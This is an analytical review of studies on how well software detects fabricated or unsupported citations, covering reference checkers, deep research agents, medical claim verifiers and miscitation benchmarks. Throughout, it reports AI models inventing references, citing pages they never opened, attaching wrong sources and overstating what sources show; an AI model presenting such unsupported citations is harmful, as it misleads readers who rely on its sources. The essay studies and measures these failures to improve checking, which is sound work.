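CiteTracer's 97.1% on real fabrications is impressive but incomplete. A program that flagged every reference it saw would have scored 100% on the same set. The false alarm rate comes only from the synthetic test, where CiteTracer also put another 23 sound references in a "potential" class meant for manual inspection. (It put the 28 real fabrications that it did not call hallucinated in the same class, so a person who inspected everything in it would have seen all 957.)

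The real fabrications used to test CiteTracer come from submissions that the organizers of ICLR 2026 and an unnamed conference had already rejected for fabricated references. ICLR had used an automated reference checker to find such papers, so the test probably includes few fabrications that are hard for a lookup to detect.

CiteAudit's real-world test is more informative because it includes sound references. At the SSRN rate, it would catch about 18 faulty references per 1,000 checked and wrongly flag 51 sound ones. That matches the number of hits from RefChecker's rates with a tenth of the false alarms, but about three in four flags would still be wrong. "Faulty" is broad here too, since Shi and colleagues count a real paper cited with the wrong author or venue as fake. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported from an earlier version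 of the paper that CiteAudit caught all 467 real faulty references and flagged 100 sound ones. In the revised version, a different model does the judging and both results are slightly worse.

In the table, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the sound references in the synthetic set but nearly half of those in the real set. The synthetic set's sound references were official BibTeX records, while the real set's came from manuscripts and preprint platforms and included abbreviations and gaps. Testing on the synthetic set alone would have missed these false alarms. Shi and colleagues also observed chatbots through their web interfaces and found that the chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

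Shi and colleagues argue that their synthetic errors resemble real ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of both. But that compares only one tool's catch rate. Mixtral, an older open model, caught 67% of the synthetic errors but only 20% of the real ones. False alarm rates on the synthetic set were close to those on the real set for five of the eight checkers, but badly misleading for the other three. On the real set, GPTZero's rate nearly tripled, GPT-5.2's jumped, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 94% to 26%.

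*CiteCheck* reports only a synthetic test, on 982 physics references. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. The scores were 98.3 out of 100 on invented works, 81.7 on real works with small metadata errors and 86.1 on correct references. The first score is high partly because of how the fakes were written. A language model was told to replace every key term in a real title and add at least one made-up name, which produced titles about things like "the HelioTrace Method". A fake that stayed closer to a real paper would be harder to reject.

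The lower scores may partly reflect faulty labels. One of the supposedly correct originals printed as an example gives the year 2009 for a preprint whose arXiv number dates it to October 2001. If references like this stayed in the test unaltered, a checker that correctly flagged the year would be marked wrong.

Hallucinator shows how much a result depends on the test, because two groups tried it on different references. In Badalova and Mayr's test it caught 88% of the faulty references and flagged 39% of the sound ones. In Li and colleagues' BibTeX test it caught 24% and flagged 3%. Hallucinator bases its verdict on titles and authors, and about two thirds of Li and colleagues' synthetic errors were in other fields, such as the year or the DOI. (The two papers credit the same code repository to different people, so at least one of them contains a metadata error of its own.)

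Small trials with ordinary chatbots look promising but omit the false alarm rate. In a list of 100 references from student dissertations, Ali and Elawady planted 10 invented references and 10 with corrupted metadata. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 invented references, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9. They don't report how many of the 80 sound references either model flagged, which is what an examiner would most need to know given GPT-5.2's result.

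### Fabrications that look right

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* lists two other patterns in invented references that a format check would pass, besides misplaced journals and recombined surnames. Some references have a well-formed but invalid DOI, or no DOI. In "title drift", the title is a near-paraphrase of a real one.

Slightly altered titles are probably the hardest of these errors for a lookup to catch, because the search finds a real paper with nearly the same title. The only error Gemini missed in Ali and Elawady's trial was an invented title that closely resembled a real one. Stricter title matching would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject references to real papers whose titles an author had shortened or mistyped.

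Models can also follow formatting instructions almost perfectly while inventing more references. In the same study, when GPT-4o without access to search was told to cite only works from a given span of recent years, the share of references that the checker could confirm fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Only 0.1% of the references had a date outside that span, so a check of format and dates would have found almost nothing wrong.

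### One hundred citations from NeurIPS 2025

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 fabricated citations by their most obvious fault. The citations came from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

| Category | What it means | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches any real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details combined | 27 |
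| Identifier hijacking | A working link to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" as the author | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that no real work has | 1 |

Ansari's last category, "semantic", covers invented titles that suit the subject. None of the five categories covers real papers cited for something they do not say.

Ansari also gave each citation a second code, most often semantic hallucination (63) or identifier hijacking (29). Counting first and second codes together, a third of the citations had an identifier belonging to another paper. A check that tests only whether a link works would pass these. To catch them, CiteCheck has a second model separately review any match that came from an identifier but has a very different title.

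The paper's main finding is that all 100 citations combined several kinds of deception, but this follows from the coding procedure, which gave every citation two codes. Ansari was the only coder, so we don't know whether another reader would have assigned the same codes. Ansari acknowledges that the boundary between total and partial fabrication is especially uncertain.

A bigger limitation is how the sample was collected. GPTZero's software scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers for references it could not verify, and the company's staff then confirmed the fabrications by hand. The software would not have flagged a real paper cited with correct details, even if that paper did not support the claim. The sample therefore excludes misattributed findings, however common they were. Ansari lists this limitation, but a reader who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that nearly all bad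 citations are invented.

The same filter may distort the mix of fabrications. In Shi and colleagues' real test, GPTZero missed 28% of the faulty references. If it tends to miss those that most resemble real papers, the true share of total fabrications is below 66%. This is a guess, because they don't break the misses down by type.

To estimate how common misattribution is, someone has to draw citations at random, regardless of whether the references resolve, and compare each one with the text of its source. The medical studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled did this.

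## Research agents that cite live web pages

Deep research agents use a language model to search the web and write a long report with links to its sources. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one. Misattribution is convenient to measure in these reports because software can open every cited page and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC did this for 14 models in May 2026. Nearly all the links worked and most of the pages were on topic, but for the typical model only about half of the citations passed a fact check.

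### Pairing sentences with pages

The agents write in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links have a fixed syntax, so a parser can find the citations without a language model. It recognizes numbered references, footnotes and inline links, and merges links to the same address. It then splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. If a passage has a link only at the end, the parser assigns that link to all the uncited sentences before it, a rule that Onweller and colleagues call backward attribution.

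Each pair then goes through the link, topic and fact tests described earlier, under these rules:

- **Link works.** Missing pages, paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts all count as failures, so the test cannot distinguish a deleted page from an address that never existed.
- **Relevant content.** An LLM judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Fact check.** An LLM judge passes the pair if the page supports the sentence's facts or is consistent with them. The pair fails if the page contradicts the facts or lacks them, or if the judge is uncertain.

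The 130 queries came from two existing test sets, DeepResearch Bench, which has research tasks in 22 fields, and BrowseComp, which tests how well agents browse the web. Each model may have answered fewer than 130. The paper reports each model's success rate, which is the share of queries for which it produced a valid cited report. Two of these rates, 83.3% and 16.7%, don't match any whole number out of 130, but all 14 match a whole number out of 30 (25 and 5 for these two).

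### Relevant pages that lack the facts

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts | On topic but unsupported, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

The last column is not in the paper, which reports the three scores separately, but it follows from them. Citations that are both on topic and supported cannot outnumber the supported ones, so

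$$P(\text{on topic, unsupported}) = P(\text{on topic}) - P(\text{on topic, supported}) \ \ge\ P(\text{on topic}) - P(\text{supported}).$$

For GPT-5.4, this gives between 46 (93.7 − 47.7) and 52.3 in every 100 citations. The upper limit is the total share of unsupported citations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range is 19 to 23 in every 100.

At least 88% (46.0/52.3) of GPT-5.4's unsupported citations passed the topic test, as did at least 81% of Claude Opus 4.5's. If the fact check's verdicts are right, a checker that opened every link and confirmed each page's subject would miss more than four in five of these models' unsupported citations.

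### Reasons to doubt the support scores

The fact-checking judge's verdicts are probably not all correct. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it. Leung and colleagues compared eight judges in the same pipeline. The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of deliberately altered claims, depending on the alteration, but wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the supported ones. Wrongly rejecting supported claims makes measured support too low.

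The table limits how far GPT-5.4's 47.7% pass rate could understate its true support rate. The judge passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so even if all of them were supported, it wrongly rejected no more than 23.2%. If the judge was equally strict with GPT-5.4 and never passed an unsupported citation, GPT-5.4's true support rate would be 47.7/76.8, or about 62%. So at least 38% of its citations were unsupported, and at least 32% were on topic but unsupported, unless the judge was harsher on GPT-5.4's sentences than on Claude's, which could happen if GPT-5.4 packs more facts into a sentence.

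The 5,000-character cut-off works in the other direction. A long article may reach the relevant passage only after the cut, and the topic judge would then mark it off topic. If the fact check found the passage, the citation would count as supported but "irrelevant", and the true number of relevant but unsupported citations would be above the lower bound. The topic judge may also have been too strict because the prompt that Leung and colleagues print for this test includes whether the page supports the claim among its criteria, which is the job of the fact check.

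A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't separate claims the page contradicts from claims the judge couldn't decide on. A contradiction is a serious finding, but an undecided case may only mean that the software retrieved an abstract and the fact was in the full text. This matters more for science than for most subjects, because so many journal articles are behind paywalls. It also means that the 52.3% can't be compared with the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas estimate for medical authors, whose citations human raters checked against the source.

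Backward attribution adds failures that a human reader might not count. Suppose an agent writes three sentences on high blood pressure and puts a link after the third. The parser pairs the link with each of the three sentences. If the agent meant the link to cover only the last one, the first two will probably fail, although their citations are missing rather than false. A model that links every sentence would avoid this penalty, so part of the gap between models may reflect where they put their links.

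The level of support depends on the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that DeepResearch Bench found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search in 2025. Those systems were older, and some of the queries may have been the same. Newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at citing, so most of the difference probably comes from how the agents were set up and how strictly each group scored them. The contrast between relevance and support within one study is more reliable than either absolute figure.

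Few of these queries were about scientific papers. The results show that a page can be on topic and still lack the facts. This should also be true for science, but the percentages may differ.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with seven different limits on the number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions.

| Cap on tool calls | GPT-5.4: on topic | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
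|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's support fell from 79% to 17%, while its links kept working and its pages stayed on topic. Both of those scores remained above 92% for both models at every level. Anyone monitoring the agents with link and topic checks alone would have seen no change. (The paper's "approximately 42%" average drop is in percentage points, the mean of 62 and 22.)

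The paper does not report how many citations each row covers, and the numbers may be small. The smallest counts that produce GPT-5.4's percentages are 11 supported citations out of 14 at two calls and 20 out of 120 at 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, they are 4 out of 5 and 11 out of 19. Even with counts this small, GPT-5.4's fall is too big to be chance if the citations are roughly independent, but the difference between Claude's first and last rows could easily be chance. Claude's steady decline across the rows in between is better evidence of a real fall than that difference.

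GPT-5.4's decline is also uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 more between 10 and 100, and another 20 in the last step, which brought it to 17%. In the main benchmark it scored 47.7%, close to its result at 10 calls. The 17% is best treated as a single extreme result until someone repeats the test.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model confuses which fact came from which page more often as it combines more passages. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against alternatives. With 150 searches, an agent may attempt more specific claims, which are harder to support than the short, general report it may write with two. It may also write longer passages with one link at the end, which would lower its score under backward attribution. Comparing the same claims at different search depths would help separate these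 explanations.

### Where in the pipeline the errors enter

A research agent is often a chain of several agents. A searcher fetches and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems built this way, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. The systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, were the top three on that benchmark's open-source leaderboard in May 2026.

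The method compares each agent's sentences only with the input that agent received. An LLM judge first looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. If the support depends on uncited passages, the agent relied on uncited input. If the input was properly cited, the agent may still have dropped the citation altogether or left out a source that the sentence needs.

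To trace an unsupported sentence in the final report, the software starts with the agent that wrote it and compares the sentence with the passage meant to support it. If the passage doesn't support the sentence, the software attributes the error to that agent. Otherwise, it moves to the agent that supplied the passage and repeats the test.

| Stage of AI-Q | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
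|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | None |
| Searcher: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

Agents rarely make mistakes when they copy from a single page, but they make many more when they combine pages. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of single-page summaries contained mistakes, compared with 46.6% of the sentences written by its researcher agent.

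AI-Q's researcher makes the most mistakes but accounts for few of the final errors, for two reasons. Many of its notes never reach the report. The software also traces errors backward, so if the researcher got a fact wrong and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the search stops at the orchestrator and misses the earlier mistake. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was at fault, whether or not another agent was too.

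Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q's final reports were citation errors. About 30% were hallucinations, and in the rest the information was in the orchestrator's input but the link was missing, incomplete or taken from an uncited note. One report gave the average duration of central banks' reserve portfolios as about 10 months for the liquid part and 27 months for the investment part. The researcher's notes had both figures with a link to a World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different World Bank document, a survey on the same subject. That citation would almost certainly pass a link test and a topic test, but the survey does not contain the figures, which may well be correct.

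The other two systems failed in different ways. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed one in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited labels from its own notes instead of web pages, which a format check could catch. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations, typically an invented, precise statistic attributed to a real source that does not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model determines the type of error, but they did not test this by running one system with different models.

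The tracing relies on an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. That agreement is high enough to locate most of the problems, but too low to distinguish 84.7% from, say, 75%.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw extracts from the pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to just under 70% without lowering the reports' quality score. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain.

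After the second repair, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%. The researcher's share rose partly because the orchestrator made fewer errors. But the researcher's error rate also rose. Multiplying the shares by the overall error rate gives an increase from roughly 5 to 7 researcher errors per 100 sentences, while orchestrator errors fell from roughly 30 to 23. The researcher's extra errors could be noise, or they could be old mistakes that the orchestrator's errors had hidden.

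### Newer agents

The leading models in these studies all have successors, and later studies use different measures. The most recent, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), scored nine systems on 40 tasks. On a 100-point scale for the quality of evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These rubric scores don't measure the share of citations that are supported. The automated evaluator agreed with human preferences on evidence only 59% of the time, its worst result on any dimension, so the ranking is weak evidence.

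Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, set agents a purely scientific task. The agents had to find papers published before 2005 on how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle, and extract the measurements along with the experimental conditions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no citations at all. An existence lookup would have found nothing to flag, yet the best of the agents, Opus 4.8, got only 39.9% of the data fields right. (Two Chinese models did much worse on existence: 45% of Qwen3.7-Plus's citations and 29% of GLM-5.2's were invented.)

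A paper that the agent failed to find counts as wrong in every field, and Opus 4.8 found only about half of the papers in a typical run, so the 39.9% is not a rate of misattribution. When Romanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the papers and an expert's instructions, it got 95.7% right, so reading is evidently not the main obstacle once a model has the right document.

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, logged which cited pages two newer models had opened while answering 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search-result snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet that short can show that a page is on topic but will often omit details and qualifications. This may also help explain the search-depth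 experiment, since more searches bring in more snippets but don't make the agent read any page more closely.

Singha Roy and colleagues looked for conclusions stronger than the cited sources justify. One report concluded that a method for training a shared model across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of their dissimilar data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited papers show that the method eases both problems without eliminating them. A check that looks for one supporting passage could easily pass this unwarranted conclusion.

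To find such cases, their software extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the cited documents twice, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, and the paper treats scores of 3 or more as materially overstated. On the 65 questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true shares may be much lower. Very few conclusions scored 5, the level that includes claims with no support.

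Giving agents the full text of the pages they had cited reduced overstatement, but mainly in combination with clear instructions to match the strength of the evidence. Luna's share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 23% with the full text alone, to 26% with the instructions alone, and to 12% with both. Sonnet 5's share fell from 61% to 25% with both.

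## Checking medical and scientific claims against the cited paper

Medicine is a useful field for testing support checks because doctors can read the same sources as the software and judge for themselves. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called SourceCheckup. A language model writes questions like those people post on medical forums, and a chatbot answers them and lists its sources. The pipeline splits each answer into single statements, and an LLM judge decides whether the listed sources support each one.

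The 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* reports that the judge agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed doctors 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with one another less often than that, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

For the preprint, five chatbots that are now old answered 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the chatbot, between 50% and 90% of answers included something that the sources did not fully support. Web search helped, but when GPT-4o used it, about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

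If the judge disagreed with the doctors on 12% of this chatbot's statements too, the doctors' own figure would be within 12 percentage points of the 30%, between 18% and 42%. The unsupported statements also seem to cluster in some answers. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only about one time in six ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), but more than half of the answers were fully supported.

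### A small verifier and seven ways to ask for citations

Running a large model on every sentence is expensive, so *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small verifiers with three billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims about each of a million PubMed articles, one that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search engine then found ten related articles for each claim, and a panel of larger models voted on whether each article supported it. From the resulting 1.5 million examples, the small models learned to rate support from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and to explain the rating.

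Both verifiers averaged about 73% accuracy on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing test sets, up from 51% before training. Large models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Two annotators reviewed 200 cases in which a verifier had disagreed with the key, and they found the verifier's answer acceptable or the claim badly written in about 70% of them. However, they could see the verifier's answer, which may have made them more likely to accept it. They did not review cases where the verifier and the key agreed, and both could be wrong in those cases.

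Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Five asked for a standard reference style, such as Vancouver or APA, and the other two asked for only a DOI or only a PMID. One of the verifiers compared each claim with the title and abstract of the article that the citation led to.

| Instruction | Citations that led to a PubMed record | Of those, unsupported: GPT-4o | Of those, unsupported: GPT-5 |
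|---|---|---|---|
| Standard style | 44.6–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| DOI only | A minority | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID only | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

Every PMID led to a real article, but hardly any of the articles supported the claims they were cited for. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so almost any plausible number matches an article. For one claim about skin moisturizers, GPT-5 cited the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. A bare PMID also includes no title or author for a lookup to compare with the record.

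A lookup would therefore rank these instructions in the wrong order. With instructions to give PMIDs, all citations pass the lookup, but only 3.7% of GPT-4o's and 14.3% of GPT-5's support the claim. With instructions to use a standard citation style, as many as half fail the lookup, but even the lowest figures in the table imply that about 20% of all citations both pass and support the claim (44.6% × 44.2%). Checking whether the cited paper is on the same topic as the claim would catch the keyhole surgery article, and probably many of the other wrong PMIDs.

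GPT-5 was not clearly more accurate than GPT-4o under the standard styles, but its answers averaged 19 to 36 claims, depending on the instruction, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. Readers therefore got more supported claims, but also had many more unsupported ones to find.

### How often human authors misquote

Estimates of how often human authors misquote their sources depend on what the researchers count. Jergas and Baethge (2015) pooled 28 studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* and estimated a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) objected that many studies divided the number of errors by the number of references selected, although an article may cite one reference several times. If a checker selects 10 references that an article cites 20 times in all and finds 3 errors,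 the error rate is 30% per reference but 15% per quotation.

Mogull recalculated the error rate from 15 studies by counting errors per quotation, and got 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas used a similarly conservative method for their newer estimate of 16.9%. That change in method probably explains much of the drop from 25.4%, since they found no sign that authors had become more careful.

This baseline suggests that Med-V1 is too strict. Jin and colleagues ran it on 57,000 citations from 6,152 clinical practice guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it rated only 54.2% of them as supported. The remaining 45.8% is about the same as the unsupported share it found in chatbot answers in a standard style. The guideline figure is probably so high because Med-V1 reads only abstracts and many of the cited facts appear only in the full text. Guideline authors are unlikely to misquote three times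 as often as other medical authors.

The chatbots' 43–56% figure is therefore not a rate of misattribution, and it does not show that they cite worse than people do. The comparison between PMIDs and standard styles is more reliable because the same verifier, with the same limitation, produced both figures.

In the guidelines, Med-V1 marked about 2,700 citations as contradicting their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the cited pilot study had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. An editor could well find it worthwhile to check about three flags to find one such error. But the annotators did not review the roughly 41% of citations that Med-V1 rated as neither supported nor contradicted. That group would include findings that a source never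 reports, as well as sound citations whose evidence is in the full text.

### Academic search tools

Specialized academic search tools attach stored references to their answers and rarely invent any. Tay tested two of these tools and found no invented references among 100, but did not check whether the tools described the cited papers correctly.

A tool can choose a real paper that is the wrong one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2024 benchmark, CiteME, in which models had to name the paper that a passage was citing. The leading models at the time were right in 4–18% of cases, agents with search tools in 35%, and human experts in about 70%. Newer models presumably do better.

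A tool can also misread the right paper. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from its tests of claim checkers. A checker accepted the claim that Nigerian doctors are the largest group of doctors in the United States who trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The cited reference exists and is on topic, but its abstract reports only that the number of Nigerian doctors had grown the most.

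Neither example comes from an academic search tool, and we know much less about how often these tools make such mistakes than about whether their references exist. SourceCheckup's result for GPT-4o with web search is a reason to expect a fair number of mistakes, although a curated index of papers should give a model better material than the open web.

### Miscitations written for a test

To measure how many miscitations a checker misses, researchers need a collection of known ones. The largest is MisciteBench, which has 6,350 miscitations, 25 for each of 254 fields. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced it along with a checker, also called BibAgent.

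For each field, the team took a highly cited recent article from the leading journal. To stop models from relying on memory, they kept the article only if none of 20 language models could answer any of ten detailed questions about it from its title, authors, journal and year. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the article, wrote sentences that miscite it, and explained each error. A second model reviewed the sentences, and then three or four experts in the field did. A sentence stayed in only if every expert agreed that it was a miscitation of the stated type.

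A fifth of the items have untraceable references or credit the wrong author, and another fifth cite a source that is no longer valid evidence, such as a retracted paper. The rest misstate what the source found, extend its findings to new populations or settings, or overstate how strong the evidence is.

BibAgent tries to settle easy cases with little compute. It picks the ten paragraphs of the source most similar to the citing sentence and narrows them to three. A small model then estimates whether any three consecutive sentences in those paragraphs support or contradict the claim. If the small model's confidence is above 90%, BibAgent accepts its verdict. Otherwise, a large reasoning model answers five times and BibAgent uses the majority answer.

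With the full text available, BibAgent scored between 80.2% and 100%, depending on the underlying model. The same models scored between 54.8% and 96.8% when simply given the whole paper. GPT-5 scored 92.1% without BibAgent and 98.8% with it.

These scores are flattering in one respect, because each system had three tries at every item and needed only one success. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the score is

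$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

A score of 92.1% could then come from a system that is right only 57% of the time on each try. The real rate per try is probably higher, since a model that fails on an item once tends to fail on it again. The scoring was strict about what counted as a success, which required both the correct verdict and the correct explanation of the error.

A more serious limitation is that every item is a miscitation, so the scores give no false alarm rate.

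### When the source is behind a paywall

For sources it cannot read, BibAgent asks what other papers say about them. It finds open-access papers that cite the source, groups their descriptions by topic, and condenses each group into one statement. Each statement $j$ gets a vote $v_j$, which is +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. It also gets a weight $\gamma_j$, based on how influential the citing papers are, and the weights add up to 1. The verdict depends on

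$$V=\sum_j v_j\gamma_j.$$

BibAgent counts a claim as supported if $V$ is above 0.3 and as a miscitation if $V$ is below −0.3. Otherwise it gives no verdict. It also abstains if fewer than six open papers cite the source. Suppose one statement with weight 0.5 supports a claim, one with weight 0.3 is neutral and one with weight 0.2 contradicts it. Then $V$ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is not above the threshold, so the claim does not count as supported.

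With the stronger models, this method scored 66–80%, compared with 22–36% for the same models using an ordinary web search. The test covered only the 3,810 easier items, such as misstated sample sizes, because the BibAgent team considered the subtler ones impossible to judge without the text. The best-of-three rule applied here too, so if the tries were independent, 66–80% would correspond to 30–42% on a single try.

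The benchmark's sources also suit the method because they are among the most cited papers in their fields. Many other papers have too few citing papers for a vote.

A vote among citing papers can also confirm a widely copied error. He et al. mention a 1980 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine that later papers widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. If the letter were behind a paywall, BibAgent would rely on those papers to judge what it said, and would probably approve the next paper that misused it in the same way.

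Having the full text does not guarantee a correct check either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave the model Qwen-Plus real citations to check. It scored 38.1 out of 100 when given the abstract and ten selected sentences from the cited paper, and 35.1 when given the entire paper. The extra text may have made the relevant passage harder to find, though the difference is small.

### Why natural errors may be harder to find

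The best scores on MisciteBench are close to perfect, but checkers do much worse on citations that real authors wrote. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on two collections, giving them only abstracts to read. SciFact has scientific claims, each reduced to a single checkable fact. The other collection has 222 citations from leading journals, largely in the authors' own words. The F1 scores below are first averaged over the three possible verdicts, then given for contradictions alone.

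| Model | SciFact, average | SciFact, contradictions | Real citations, average | Real citations, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 84.9 | 85.6 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 33.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after training on the task | 87.4 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 18.8 |

This large drop has other causes besides the way the errors arose. For the real citations, Huang, Zhang and colleagues counted partly supported claims as contradictions, so a checker that let a small inaccuracy pass lost points. Some of the evidence was also missing from the abstracts. All of these models were released by mid-2025, and newer ones may do better on both collections.

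Planted errors are still probably easier to catch than real ones. The model that wrote each MisciteBench item distorted a particular passage, so that one passage is usually enough to expose the error. By contrast, in He and colleagues' collection of 1,444 real citations, annotators selected an average of more than seven relevant sentences per claim. MisciteBench also excludes any item on which the experts could not agree, which makes the answer key more reliable but removes the borderline cases that make real checking hard.

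Real citing sentences are also messier. They often contain several claims at once, mix in the citing author's own ideas, and describe a result from a different angle than the source does. Before checking a sentence, software by He and colleagues trims it, rephrases it as a statement about "the study", and explicitly links its separate claims. These changes raised F1 scores by 10–12% on average, mostly because the checker found better evidence in the source. If tidying a sentence helps this much, tests that use tidy sentences from the start will overstate how well checkers handle real ones.

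Planted errors are not always easier to detect than real ones. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a detector that also uses the network of citations between papers. It scored 0.85 on errors that people had found in real papers and 0.77 on planted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison is loose because the planted errors were in computer science papers and came from a different dataset.

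### How reliable the experts are

All of these tests rely on experts to decide which claims are supported, and experts miss a lot. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check reports that research agents had written on questions from the specialists' own fields. This was harder than comparing a sentence with one paper, because the experts had to judge each claim against the literature as a whole. The team mixed in claims whose correct label it already knew, without telling the experts which ones they were. The final test set included 143 of these claims, 120 with a planted error and 23 that were sound.

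The experts labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). If they accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87. So between 28% and 47% of the planted errors got past an expert, assuming that anyone who noticed an error also chose the right label for it.

The team then showed the experts an AI agent's verdict and evidence for each claim where the verdict differed from their label, and let them revise the label. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the experts had labeled 130 of the 143 claims correctly (90.9%).

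In the first round, the agent was right about 40 claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts accepted its correction on 32 of them. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had got right, and it misled them on 4. Both were wrong about another 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of those. The experts were therefore fairly good at choosing between two arguments, but the procedure did not help when both sides were wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from the experts reviewing the claims a second time, rather than from the agent.

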